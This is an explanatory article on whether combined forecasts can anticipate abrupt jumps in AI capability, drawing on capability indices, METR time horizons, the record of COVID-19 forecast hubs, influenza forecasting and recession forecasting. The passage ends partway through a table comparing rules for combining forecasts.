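# Can forecast aggregates anticipate abrupt changes in AI capabilities?

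## What are forecast aggregates, and what counts as an abrupt change in AI capabilities?

A forecast aggregate is a single forecast made by combining many. Economists average one another's predictions of growth, and public health agencies pool the output of competing epidemic models. More recently, people have applied the same methods to AI capabilities, meaning what AI models can do and how reliably they do it. Governments and AI companies rely on such forecasts when they decide how soon safeguards must be ready. Their plans assume a certain pace of progress, so a sudden change could leave them with much less time than they expected.

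Not every forecast of AI capability is an aggregate. The simplest kind of forecast is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster fits a curve to past data and extends it. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on a single scale of capability, finds that the best ones gained about 0.55 units a year, and extends that trend to October 2028.

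An ensemble combines several statistical or mechanistic models. A weather service that announces a 70% chance of rain has usually simulated the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions and counted the runs that produced rain. A crowd median or expert median is the middle forecast from a group of people, as when the organiser of a fair takes the middle of a hundred visitors' guesses at the number of sweets in a jar. Forecasts that come with probabilities can be combined in more than one way. A linear pool averages the probabilities, so a minority scenario keeps its weight. Quantile averaging takes the mean or median of the forecasters' quantiles, which are the values that each forecaster thinks the outcome has a stated chance of staying below.

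### Two measures of AI capability

Forecasters need a number to forecast, and they usually get it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a benchmark can't distinguish bad models from extremely bad ones, which both score 0%, or good models from extremely good ones, which both score 100%. Models now improve so fast that they don't stay between those scores for long.

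Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which stitches many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each AI model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

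Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, much as a chess federation calculates ratings from the results of games. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any straight-line rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues explain that the predicted scores stay the same if one adds the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or doubles every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

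The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It expresses capability as the length of task a model can handle, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve for the probability of success, p, against the human time, t:

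log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half. For an invented model with a = 4.2, b = 0.6 and t in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes, because the model succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks. The model may finish a 128-minute task in much less than 128 minutes. Its chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

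The human times are less reliable than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed a version of METR's suite with 228 tasks. For 29% of them, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. The suite also had too few hard tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version of the suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

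The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracked the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb from the launch of the index that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

### Jumps, slope changes and smooth acceleration

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates a series, such as its level or slope. Breaks can affect a forecast quite differently. The example below uses an invented index that starts at 100 and normally gains two points a quarter.

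| Quarter | No change | Level jump | Slope change | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104.5 |
| 3 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 108 | 114 | 110 | 111 |
| 5 | 110 | 116 | 114 | 115 |
| 6 | 112 | 118 | 118 | 119.5 |
| 7 | 114 | 120 | 122 | 124.5 |
| 8 | 116 | 122 | 126 | 130 |

In a level jump, the series rises once above its trend and then resumes the old slope. Here the jump adds six points in quarter 4, and the old forecast stays six points too low from then on. In a slope change, the rate of progress changes permanently, here from two points a quarter to four. The old forecast is only two points too low in quarter 4, which could pass for noise, but it is ten points too low by quarter 8 and the gap is still growing. This error is smaller than the level jump's for the first two quarters and larger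 from quarter 7 on. Under smooth acceleration, each quarterly gain is larger than the last, here by half a point. There is no break in any single quarter, but an analyst who fits two straight lines to the series will still find a "breakpoint" somewhere in the middle.

An abrupt change is a jump in level or a change in slope that happens over a period much shorter than the one being forecast. Research on epidemics and recessions deals mostly with turning points, when a series switches between rising and falling. AI capability has not declined, so the nearest equivalent is a change in slope.

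Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the axis. Suppose the "no change" column continues at two points a quarter, and every five points double the time horizon, which starts at one hour in quarter 0. The time horizon reaches 4 hours in quarter 5 and 16 hours in quarter 10. The tenth quarter alone adds nearly 4 hours, more than the first five combined. This growth looks abrupt on a linear axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The trend forecast made in quarter 0 is still right.

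Real measurements are harder to interpret because they can be very uncertain. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses one example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That increase is larger in hours than the combined gains of all earlier models. It is also about 1.25 doublings, compared with about 0.4 under the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year. If the 12-hour estimate is accurate, the change was fast in both hours and doublings. However, the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the figure for Opus 4.5.

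### Is the kink in the AI or in the ruler?

A logarithmic axis does not settle what counts as abrupt, because AI capability has no natural unit comparable to the metre or the second. When an index is built from test scores, the data mostly fix the order of the models, while the distances between them depend on modelling choices. Stretching one part of the scale would bend a straight trend line without changing any model's rank. Epoch AI acknowledges that the absolute values of its index mean nothing, but holds that the scale is linear and that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. That interpretation assumes that every benchmark follows the same sigmoid curve, differing only in position and steepness. It also depends on which benchmarks are included. If people design new benchmarks mainly around skills that new models are good at, the index may rise faster partly for that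 reason.

Nguyen and Fithian found an uneven stretch of this sort in the time horizon. They used a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI, and the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models, whatever their length. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If an AI's underlying ability grew at a steady rate, its time horizon would rise quickly through that range and then more slowly.

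This kink probably did little to distort METR's published chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability directly, and after rescaling, their estimates matched METR's figures almost exactly (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR's simpler method may have been measuring ability all along, although METR reported the results as time horizons. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they are concerned about what comes next, because METR has just added longer tasks, and the relation between human time and difficulty may not be the same for those tasks.

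Only errors that grow with time matter for detecting a change of pace. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the doubling time. Some errors mainly affect recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is too small to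 create a false large break but enough to obscure a modest one.

The choice of tasks can make a far bigger difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the ECI with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how AI performs in their research work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam is a commentator arguing a case, and tidy test tasks differ from office work. Still, a forecast can be right about test tasks and badly wrong about office work.

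Forecasts of an index can still be tested. If a forecaster predicts a value of 155 and the actual value is 165, the forecast was wrong, whatever the units mean. It is harder to infer from a bend in the index that AI progress sped up, and a second measure that is built differently helps. The ECI and the time horizon are only partly independent, because both use S-shaped curves and tasks that a computer can mark.

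### What it would mean to anticipate a change

People who ask whether forecasts anticipated a change may mean any of three things. Take the slope change in the table, which begins after quarter 3. A forecaster could name the change in advance by stating in quarter 3 or earlier that the pace is about to double, which is a very demanding standard. A forecaster could instead give the change a fair probability, say 10% for a doubling of pace within the year, so that across many such forecasts the change happens about one time in ten. Or the forecaster could miss the change beforehand but recognise it soon after it starts, in quarter 5 or 6. The detection delay is the time between the start of a break and its detection by a stated test. A longer delay leaves less warning time, which is the time between recognising that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival.

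A median alone does not show whether a forecaster gave the change a fair probability. The median for quarter 4 can be 108 whether the forecaster puts the chance of a sharp acceleration at 1% or 20%. Checking this requires a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40, so the range from 15 to 40 hours is a 60% interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. Over many forecasts, 60% intervals should contain about 60% of outcomes, and 95% intervals about 95%.

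Anyone can achieve high coverage with very wide intervals, so statisticians also penalise width. The weighted interval score penalises both width and misses, and lower is better. An interval that should miss with probability q scores its width plus 2/q times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The weighted score multiplies each interval's score by its q/2, sums the results, adds half the distance between the median and the outcome, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. If the year ended at 30 hours, Cotra's forecast would score 5.3; at 60 hours it would score 28.7. A more cautious forecaster with the same median and an interval from 15 to 70 hours would score 9.3 and 19.3, which is worse in an ordinary year but better when progress jumps.

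Averaging forecast accuracy over a long period can hide a failure to anticipate an abrupt change. A forecaster who issues a 95% interval every quarter for five years and misses once has exactly the intended coverage, 19 out of 20, even if the miss came in the quarter when the pace of progress doubled. Testing whether forecasts anticipate abrupt changes therefore requires scoring the quarters around the change separately.

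## How did combined forecasts perform when epidemics and economies turned?

Few AI forecasts are old enough to score around a change in the pace of progress. Epidemic forecasters have a longer record. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they published millions of forecasts in a standard format, learned the outcomes within weeks, and saw the epidemic change direction several times. Economists have forecast growth for decades, although recessions come less often than epidemic waves.

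### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. More than 90 groups took part, including universities, companies and independent forecasters. Some of their models simulated how infections spread, and others extended recent trends. Each week, the teams predicted the number of reported deaths in each state and nationally for each of the next four weeks. The Hub added case forecasts in July 2020 and also collected forecasts of hospital admissions.

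Teams submitted quantiles rather than single numbers. For cases they submitted seven, from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th, so the outermost pair formed a 95% prediction interval. The organisers built the case ensemble by taking the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile, weighting every team equally. This is a form of quantile averaging. If five teams' medians for next week's cases in a state were 8,000, 9,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 20,000, the ensemble's median would be 10,000.

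They compared the ensemble with a baseline that needed no knowledge of epidemics. The baseline's median forecast for each coming week was the latest weekly figure, and the width of its intervals depended on how much the figure had changed from week to week in the past. A model's relative score is its weighted interval score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for forecasts the model did not submit. A value below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

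### Deaths: a strong average record

The ensemble forecast COVID-19 deaths more accurately than any other model in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared 28 models, including the ensemble and a baseline, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble's relative score was 0.61, so its error was 39% lower than the baseline's. The two closest models scored 0.63 and 0.64. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals 53% of the time.

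The ensemble's advantage was consistency. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location and the only one to rank in the top half on more than three quarters of its forecasts, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model. A health agency that must choose a forecast before it knows which team will do well that month has good reason to choose the ensemble.

However, these averages include many weeks in which little changed. Cramer and colleagues also examined four waves in which deaths rose or fell quickly. The models generally predicted too few deaths during the rise and too many during the fall. In the North Dakota and Florida waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because the intervals were very wide. The ensemble's worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts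 was in early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 other models did better.

### Cases: failure during the waves

Case forecasts were much less reliable than death forecasts, though they should have been more useful because people test positive well before they die. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline on state forecasts, and 11 beat it on national ones. The ensemble was among those that beat it on both.

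During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. In November 2020, the ensemble's coverage was that low even one week ahead. The worst results came at the start of the Omicron wave. In the last set of ensemble forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon from one to four weeks. The national ensemble also missed a large drop in cases in January 2021, when only its one-week-ahead interval contained the outcome.

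The 9.7 million forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. About 9.4 million were for individual counties, and cases in neighbouring counties tend to rise and fall together. The country went through only a few waves in this period. Still, the forecasts failed in the same way in three waves with different causes, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

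Lopez and colleagues compared results across the course of an epidemic by assigning each week in each state to one of four phases. They assigned the phases using the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases grow when this number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

| Phase | Definition | How most teams' forecasts did |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 90% probability that the reproduction number is above 1 | Worst scores; predicted too few cases |
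| Peak | Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase | Better scores; often predicted a further rise |
| Decreasing | 90% probability that the reproduction number is below 1 | Second-worst scores; predicted too many cases |
| Nadir (low point) | Weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase | Better scores and the highest coverage; often predicted a further fall |

The ensemble scored better in every phase than the baseline did on average across all phases. Only one other model did so. It was also a combination, of three machine-learning models, and its team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The baseline did relatively well at peaks, where a flat forecast is nearly right, and worse in the other phases. It still beat most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases. Its prediction of no change was wrong in those weeks, but its intervals were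 wide enough to limit the scoring penalty, while most teams had more sophisticated models and were too confident in them.

The forecasts also did poorly at predicting whether cases would rise or fall. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as "increasing" if it gave at least a 75% chance that cases would exceed the latest figure. Such forecasts were most common for peak weeks, when growth was ending. For weeks of actual growth or decline, only a minority of forecasts were confident about the direction.

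Lopez and colleagues sorted forecasts by the week being predicted, so the better scores for peak and nadir weeks in the table don't show that forecasters handled the turning points well. If a team made a forecast at the low point for a date three weeks later, and cases were growing by then, the error counts against the increasing phase. The poor scores for that phase therefore include both failures to predict an upturn and underestimates of growth that had already begun.

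The second kind was clearly common. In many of the worst periods, the ensemble forecast an increase as possible or probable but underestimated its rate. These cases are the closest in the record to a slope change in AI capabilities, where everyone expects the series to rise but is unsure how fast.

### Why the Hub shortened its forecasts

The Hub's leaders noticed these problems during the pandemic and shortened some of their official forecasts in response (Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2021). On 6 September 2021, they cut case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two. On 27 September, they cut them to one week and limited forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days. They kept death forecasts at four weeks.

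They did not set a criterion in advance. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast was reliable enough to publish if the coverage of its 95% intervals had never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had failed this test. A few bad weeks would not have been enough to show that a forecast was unreliable, because forecasts tend to miss in all the states at the same time.

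Average coverage made the ensemble's failures look milder than they were in the worst weeks. One week ahead, its 95% intervals contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. At three and four weeks, coverage for cases was below 80%, which is poor, but the average obscured long runs of accurate forecasts followed by several consecutive weeks of failure during a wave. Reich and colleagues warned that three- and four-week forecasts could look accurate for many months before failing this way, so they said they would want to see good forecasts through both the rise and the fall of another wave before restoring the longer horizons.

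The Hub kept producing the longer forecasts for research but left them out of its public reports. In November 2021 it also began using a weighted ensemble of models with good records. Lopez and colleagues found that an earlier weighted version had done no better than the simple median. When Omicron arrived, even the one-week case forecasts failed. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that December.

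### The same pattern in Europe

*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 15 models from a separate hub over 12 weeks from January to March 2021, when a new variant reversed a trend. Bracher and colleagues had registered their evaluation plan beforehand, so they could not choose measures to suit the results.

German cases had been falling that winter, but the more contagious Alpha variant was replacing the original virus. Newspapers discussed a possible new wave in early February, and on 10 February Germany's public health institute reported that Alpha's share was rising steadily, though it cautioned that the samples might not be representative. Cases began to rise again in the second half of the month. Most models and the ensemble predicted a rise only after it had appeared in the case data on 27 February.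 Only two of the teams forecasting for Germany built the variant into their models, starting on 1 March. One of those models went directly from the most optimistic forecast in the group to the most pessimistic.

On 15 February, one model did predict an upturn, although a slower one than occurred. It extrapolated growth county by county and may have picked up early increases in a few states. However, earlier in the same decline, it had predicted turns that did not happen. Its 95% intervals for German cases one week ahead contained only a quarter of the outcomes, and its average score was worse than the baseline's. Two weeks ahead, it had the worst score of all the models Bracher and colleagues compared. Its record in mid-February gave little reason to trust it over the ensemble.

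The Polish peak is a better example of foresight. Cases peaked in the week ending 3 April. In late March, the ensemble still predicted a sustained increase, but two models from Polish teams predicted the downturn. Both models simulated the behaviour of individual people, and both teams had expected the government to tighten restrictions, as it did on 27 March. For cases two weeks ahead, one of these models had a lower (better) average score, 11,380, than the ensemble (16,241) or the baseline (22,709). The ensemble included both models, but its median forecast did not reflect the downturn they predicted.

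Bracher and colleagues also pooled these results with those from an earlier study of autumn 2020. The ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths contained the outcome close to 95% of the time, even four weeks ahead. For cases four weeks ahead, they contained it in 13 of 19 weeks in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. Three and four weeks ahead, the ensemble did not beat a forecast of no change.

In March 2021, a European hub began collecting COVID-19 forecasts for 32 countries. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) analysed its first year. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% of those for deaths. For cases, the ensemble lost most of its advantage over the baseline as the horizon lengthened, with its relative score worsening from 0.62 one week ahead to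 0.90 four weeks ahead. For deaths, the score worsened only from 0.69 to 0.76. Sherratt and colleagues observed that forecasts did well in stable periods and poorly at longer horizons around changes of direction, but they did not calculate separate scores for the weeks around those changes.

In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the European data to test whether a larger or better-chosen group of models would have helped. They built many alternative ensembles from the same models. Accuracy improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, and more slowly after that. Choosing the models with the best recent scores gave no clear gain over including every model. These results are averages over a whole year, so they might hide a benefit from larger ensembles at turning points.

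### Influenza after the pandemic

COVID-19 forecasters had to cope with a new disease, new variants, lockdowns and changes in testing. Influenza is more familiar, and the CDC has run forecasting challenges for it since the 2013–14 season. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) evaluated forecasts of weekly hospital admissions in the first two seasons for which the CDC used that measure (*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*).

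Influenza arrived early in the 2022–23 season. Weekly hospital admissions rose sharply through October and November and peaked at 26,600 in early December. The ensemble was the fifth most accurate model over the season, with a relative score of 0.77, and its 95% intervals contained 81% of outcomes. Coverage one week ahead fell to 29% in late November, during the steep rise, and the lowest coverage four weeks ahead was 15%. In 2021–22, when admissions changed more slowly, coverage never fell below 75% one week ahead or 62% four weeks ahead.

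Long experience with a disease therefore did not prevent the problem. But the hospital data were new, so teams had little history for setting the width of their intervals, and the 2022–23 season came unusually early. A more typical season would be easier to forecast.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast

All three COVID-19 hubs did better on deaths than on cases, mainly because a rise in infections shows up in positive tests before it shows up in deaths. Teams forecasting deaths could therefore use rising case counts as an early signal, and nearly all the models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case data. Teams forecasting cases had no comparable signal in the standard health data.

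This gave death forecasters a chance to predict turning points as well as trends. On 4 January 2021, the ensemble for Germany predicted that deaths would start to fall, two weeks before they did. A week later, after an unexpectedly large increase, it went back to predicting a rise, then switched again. On 22 February, the ensemble for Poland correctly predicted that deaths would begin to rise. Its median did not show how long the rise would last, but the later outcomes were inside its wide 95% intervals.

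Sherratt and colleagues give further reasons. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast for more than two weeks ahead depends on several rounds of infection that have not happened yet. The forecast holds only if transmission and testing stay much the same. The delay from infection to death varies widely from person to person, so a sudden spike in infections leads to a longer, smoother curve of deaths. Countries also recorded deaths more consistently than cases.

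The good record on deaths is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. Infections had usually turned already, and forecasters were estimating when deaths would follow. That helps a hospital plan its staffing, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to act before infections rise.

### Recessions

Economists have a longer record with fewer turning points. The survey firm Consensus Economics asks banks and research institutes for their growth forecasts each month and publishes the average. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied these averages for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, including 153 recessions (years in which a country's output fell). By April of the year before, the average forecast had predicted only five of them.

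Forecasters realised that recession years would be different and revised their forecasts faster than in other years. But the revisions were too small, and forecasters underestimated how severe the recession was until the year was almost over. Official bodies and private economists made nearly the same forecasts, so combining the two groups would have added little.

Recessions occurred in roughly one in ten cases across the 63 countries and 23 years, so an economist who knew nothing else would give a recession a 10% chance and still expect growth. Predicting only five of 153 recessions is therefore less of a failure than it sounds. The consensus averages each economist's single growth forecast, so it doesn't show whether economists gave recessions a fair probability a year ahead. The slow revisions are stronger evidence against the forecasters, because their forecasts still lagged after recessions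 had started.

Economists also sometimes predict recessions that do not come. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a US recession within the next year at 63% on average, but the economy kept growing. That single outcome does not prove that 63% was unreasonable. Still, a forecasting record should include false alarms as well as missed recessions, because a forecaster who predicted a recession every year would never miss one.

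Judging forecasts only at turning points rewards models that constantly predict change, such as the one that foresaw the German upturn after several false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and it applies to epidemics too. Bracher et al. and Cramer et al. both warn against such evaluations. Even well-calibrated intervals sometimes miss, and the misses tend to fall in weeks when something unusual happens.

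The case forecasts failed even when judged across all weeks, not only at turning points. The US ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes three and four weeks ahead. Accurate forecasts in the quiet months did not make up for the misses during the waves, so the intervals were too narrow overall.

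## Why did averaging many forecasts not help, and do the same causes apply to AI?

Over a year or more, the pandemic ensembles beat most of their members, so averaging did help. It helped much less in the weeks when the trend changed, which is when people most needed good forecasts. This failure had several causes, and each matters for AI forecasts only if the same conditions hold.

### Shared errors

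Averaging reduces error because forecasters' mistakes partly cancel out. If one team's forecast is 1,000 cases too high and another's is 1,000 too low, their average is right, but if both are 1,000 too low, the average is also 1,000 too low.

A short calculation shows how much cancellation to expect. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors that average zero over time and have variance σ². The variance is the average squared error, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of an error. Suppose also that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average forecast's error is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

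variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term, (1 − r)/n, and leaves r unchanged. With 25 forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average's error is 0.616 times that of one forecaster's, and the standard deviation is 0.78 times as large. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.20 times as large. The table gives the standard deviation of the average's error as a share of one forecaster's.

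| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.6, 25 forecasters are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally skilled and that nobody is consistently biased. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) sets out a more general theory, in which each person's judgements have their own mean and variance and may correlate with other people's. A shared bias does more damage than correlation, because averaging does not reduce it at all. Suppose an index has gained two points a quarter for years and has just sped up to four. If twenty-five forecasters estimate the pace from past data, their individual estimates will vary slightly around two, and their average will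 be very close to two even though the pace is now four.

The average of a lopsided set of forecasts can still be accurate, because a few forecasts far above the outcome can balance many that are slightly below it. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found almost no correlation (0.03) between how lopsided the forecasts were in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters and how far their average missed. Errors can't balance this way when every forecast is too low, and most COVID-19 teams' forecasts were too low when cases were rising.

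*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) measured the effect of shared errors on the US Hub's case forecasts. The ensemble's average error was 66% of the error from repeating the latest figure. The best single model's was 67%, so combining the models barely improved on the best of them. Averaging 28 equally good, unbiased models with independent errors would have cut the error to less than a fifth of a single model's.

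Becker and colleagues found that European ensembles mixing mechanistic and statistical models were not clearly better than ensembles built from one type. Nor did ensembles do better when their members' predictions were further apart. The samples were small and included no near-identical models, so the result does not show that diversity is worthless. One plausible explanation is that models of different types were working from much the same case counts, and a new method helps little without new information about the coming change.

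Forecasts of AI capability probably share errors too. Many forecasters start from the same few public charts, such as METR's time horizon and Epoch's index, and these two measures rise closely together. A thousand people who have all looked at METR's chart may together have little more information than the chart contains. How strongly forecasters' errors correlate is still unknown, and measuring it would take many resolved forecasts.

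*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested AI models on forecasting world events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. By the formula above, consulting three such models is worth about 1.2 independent forecasts (the paper's own figure is 1.3). Part of this correlation may be unavoidable, because if two forecasters independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both were too low by the same amount. But the models could have done better, since the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

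*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) studied 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and concluded that the best combinations use models that are accurate and weakly correlated with each other. The questions were general rather than about AI progress, but the results suggest that adding more AI models to a panel of AI forecasters would not make it much better informed, despite its larger size.

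### Forecasts that assume nothing else will change

The US Hub explicitly asked for unconditional forecasts, which account for every way restrictions, behaviour or the virus might change and weight each by its probability. But most teams assumed a particular future in their models, and many of them simply assumed that present conditions would continue. This made their forecasts conditional, as in "Cases will reach 12,000 if restrictions stay as they are."

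Leaving out a possible change makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new variant will push cases far above the forecast, and every team ignores it. Even if their 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time when no variant appears, overall coverage will be only 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. The misses will cluster in the weeks when the variant spreads. Averaging can't fix this because none of the forecasts includes the variant.

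Lopez and colleagues found that only three of the 26 case models and seven of the 28 death models they evaluated assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Even among those three case models, only one beat the no-change baseline both nationally and in the states. A team that expects behaviour to change must still predict when and by how much.

Results from Germany and Poland also fit this explanation. Bracher and colleagues compared autumn 2020, when governments kept changing their restrictions, with early 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. Most models struggled to beat the no-change baseline for cases in the autumn, but most beat it in early 2021. Changing restrictions may not explain the whole difference, because German cases were flat for part of the autumn, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat. Still, the models did better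 when their assumption of stable conditions was closer to the truth.

Trend extrapolations of AI capability are conditional in the same way. When Ho and colleagues extend a gain of 0.55 units a year to 2028, their result depends on the causes of past gains continuing at the same pace. Computing power might grow more slowly, a new training method might work unusually well, or AI systems might start to speed up AI research. A fitted line accounts for these possibilities only to the extent that similar past changes widened the scatter around it.

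People can do better than a fitted line because they can assign a probability to an event that has never happened, but only if they think of it first. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues that in AI the true explanation is likely to be missing from forecasters' list of possibilities. Its example is the rise of large language models, which most observers, including researchers who had thought about advanced AI for years, failed to predict.

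The forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes a related mistake in pandemic and AI forecasting: predicting a number well while ignoring how people will react to it. Its author expected countries with and without lockdowns to differ more than they did, because the forecast overlooked that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay at home anyway. The author also failed to foresee how much ChatGPT would change public concern about AI risks. The author admits that this may be hindsight, but the examples show that a forecast can depend on an assumption the forecaster never noticed making.

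### The rule for combining the forecasts

Sometimes a few forecasters do see a change coming, and whether the aggregate reflects their warning depends on the rule for combining forecasts. Suppose 70% of forecasters expect a value of 10 and 30% expect 20, and each gives a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Three common rules produce very different results.

| Rule | Median | 95% interval | Chance of a value above 18 |
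|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the quantiles | 10 | 8.0 to 12.0 | Almost none |
| Mean of the quantiles | 13 | 11.0 to 15.0 | Almost none |
| Linear pool | 10.6 | 8.2 to 21.4 | 29% |

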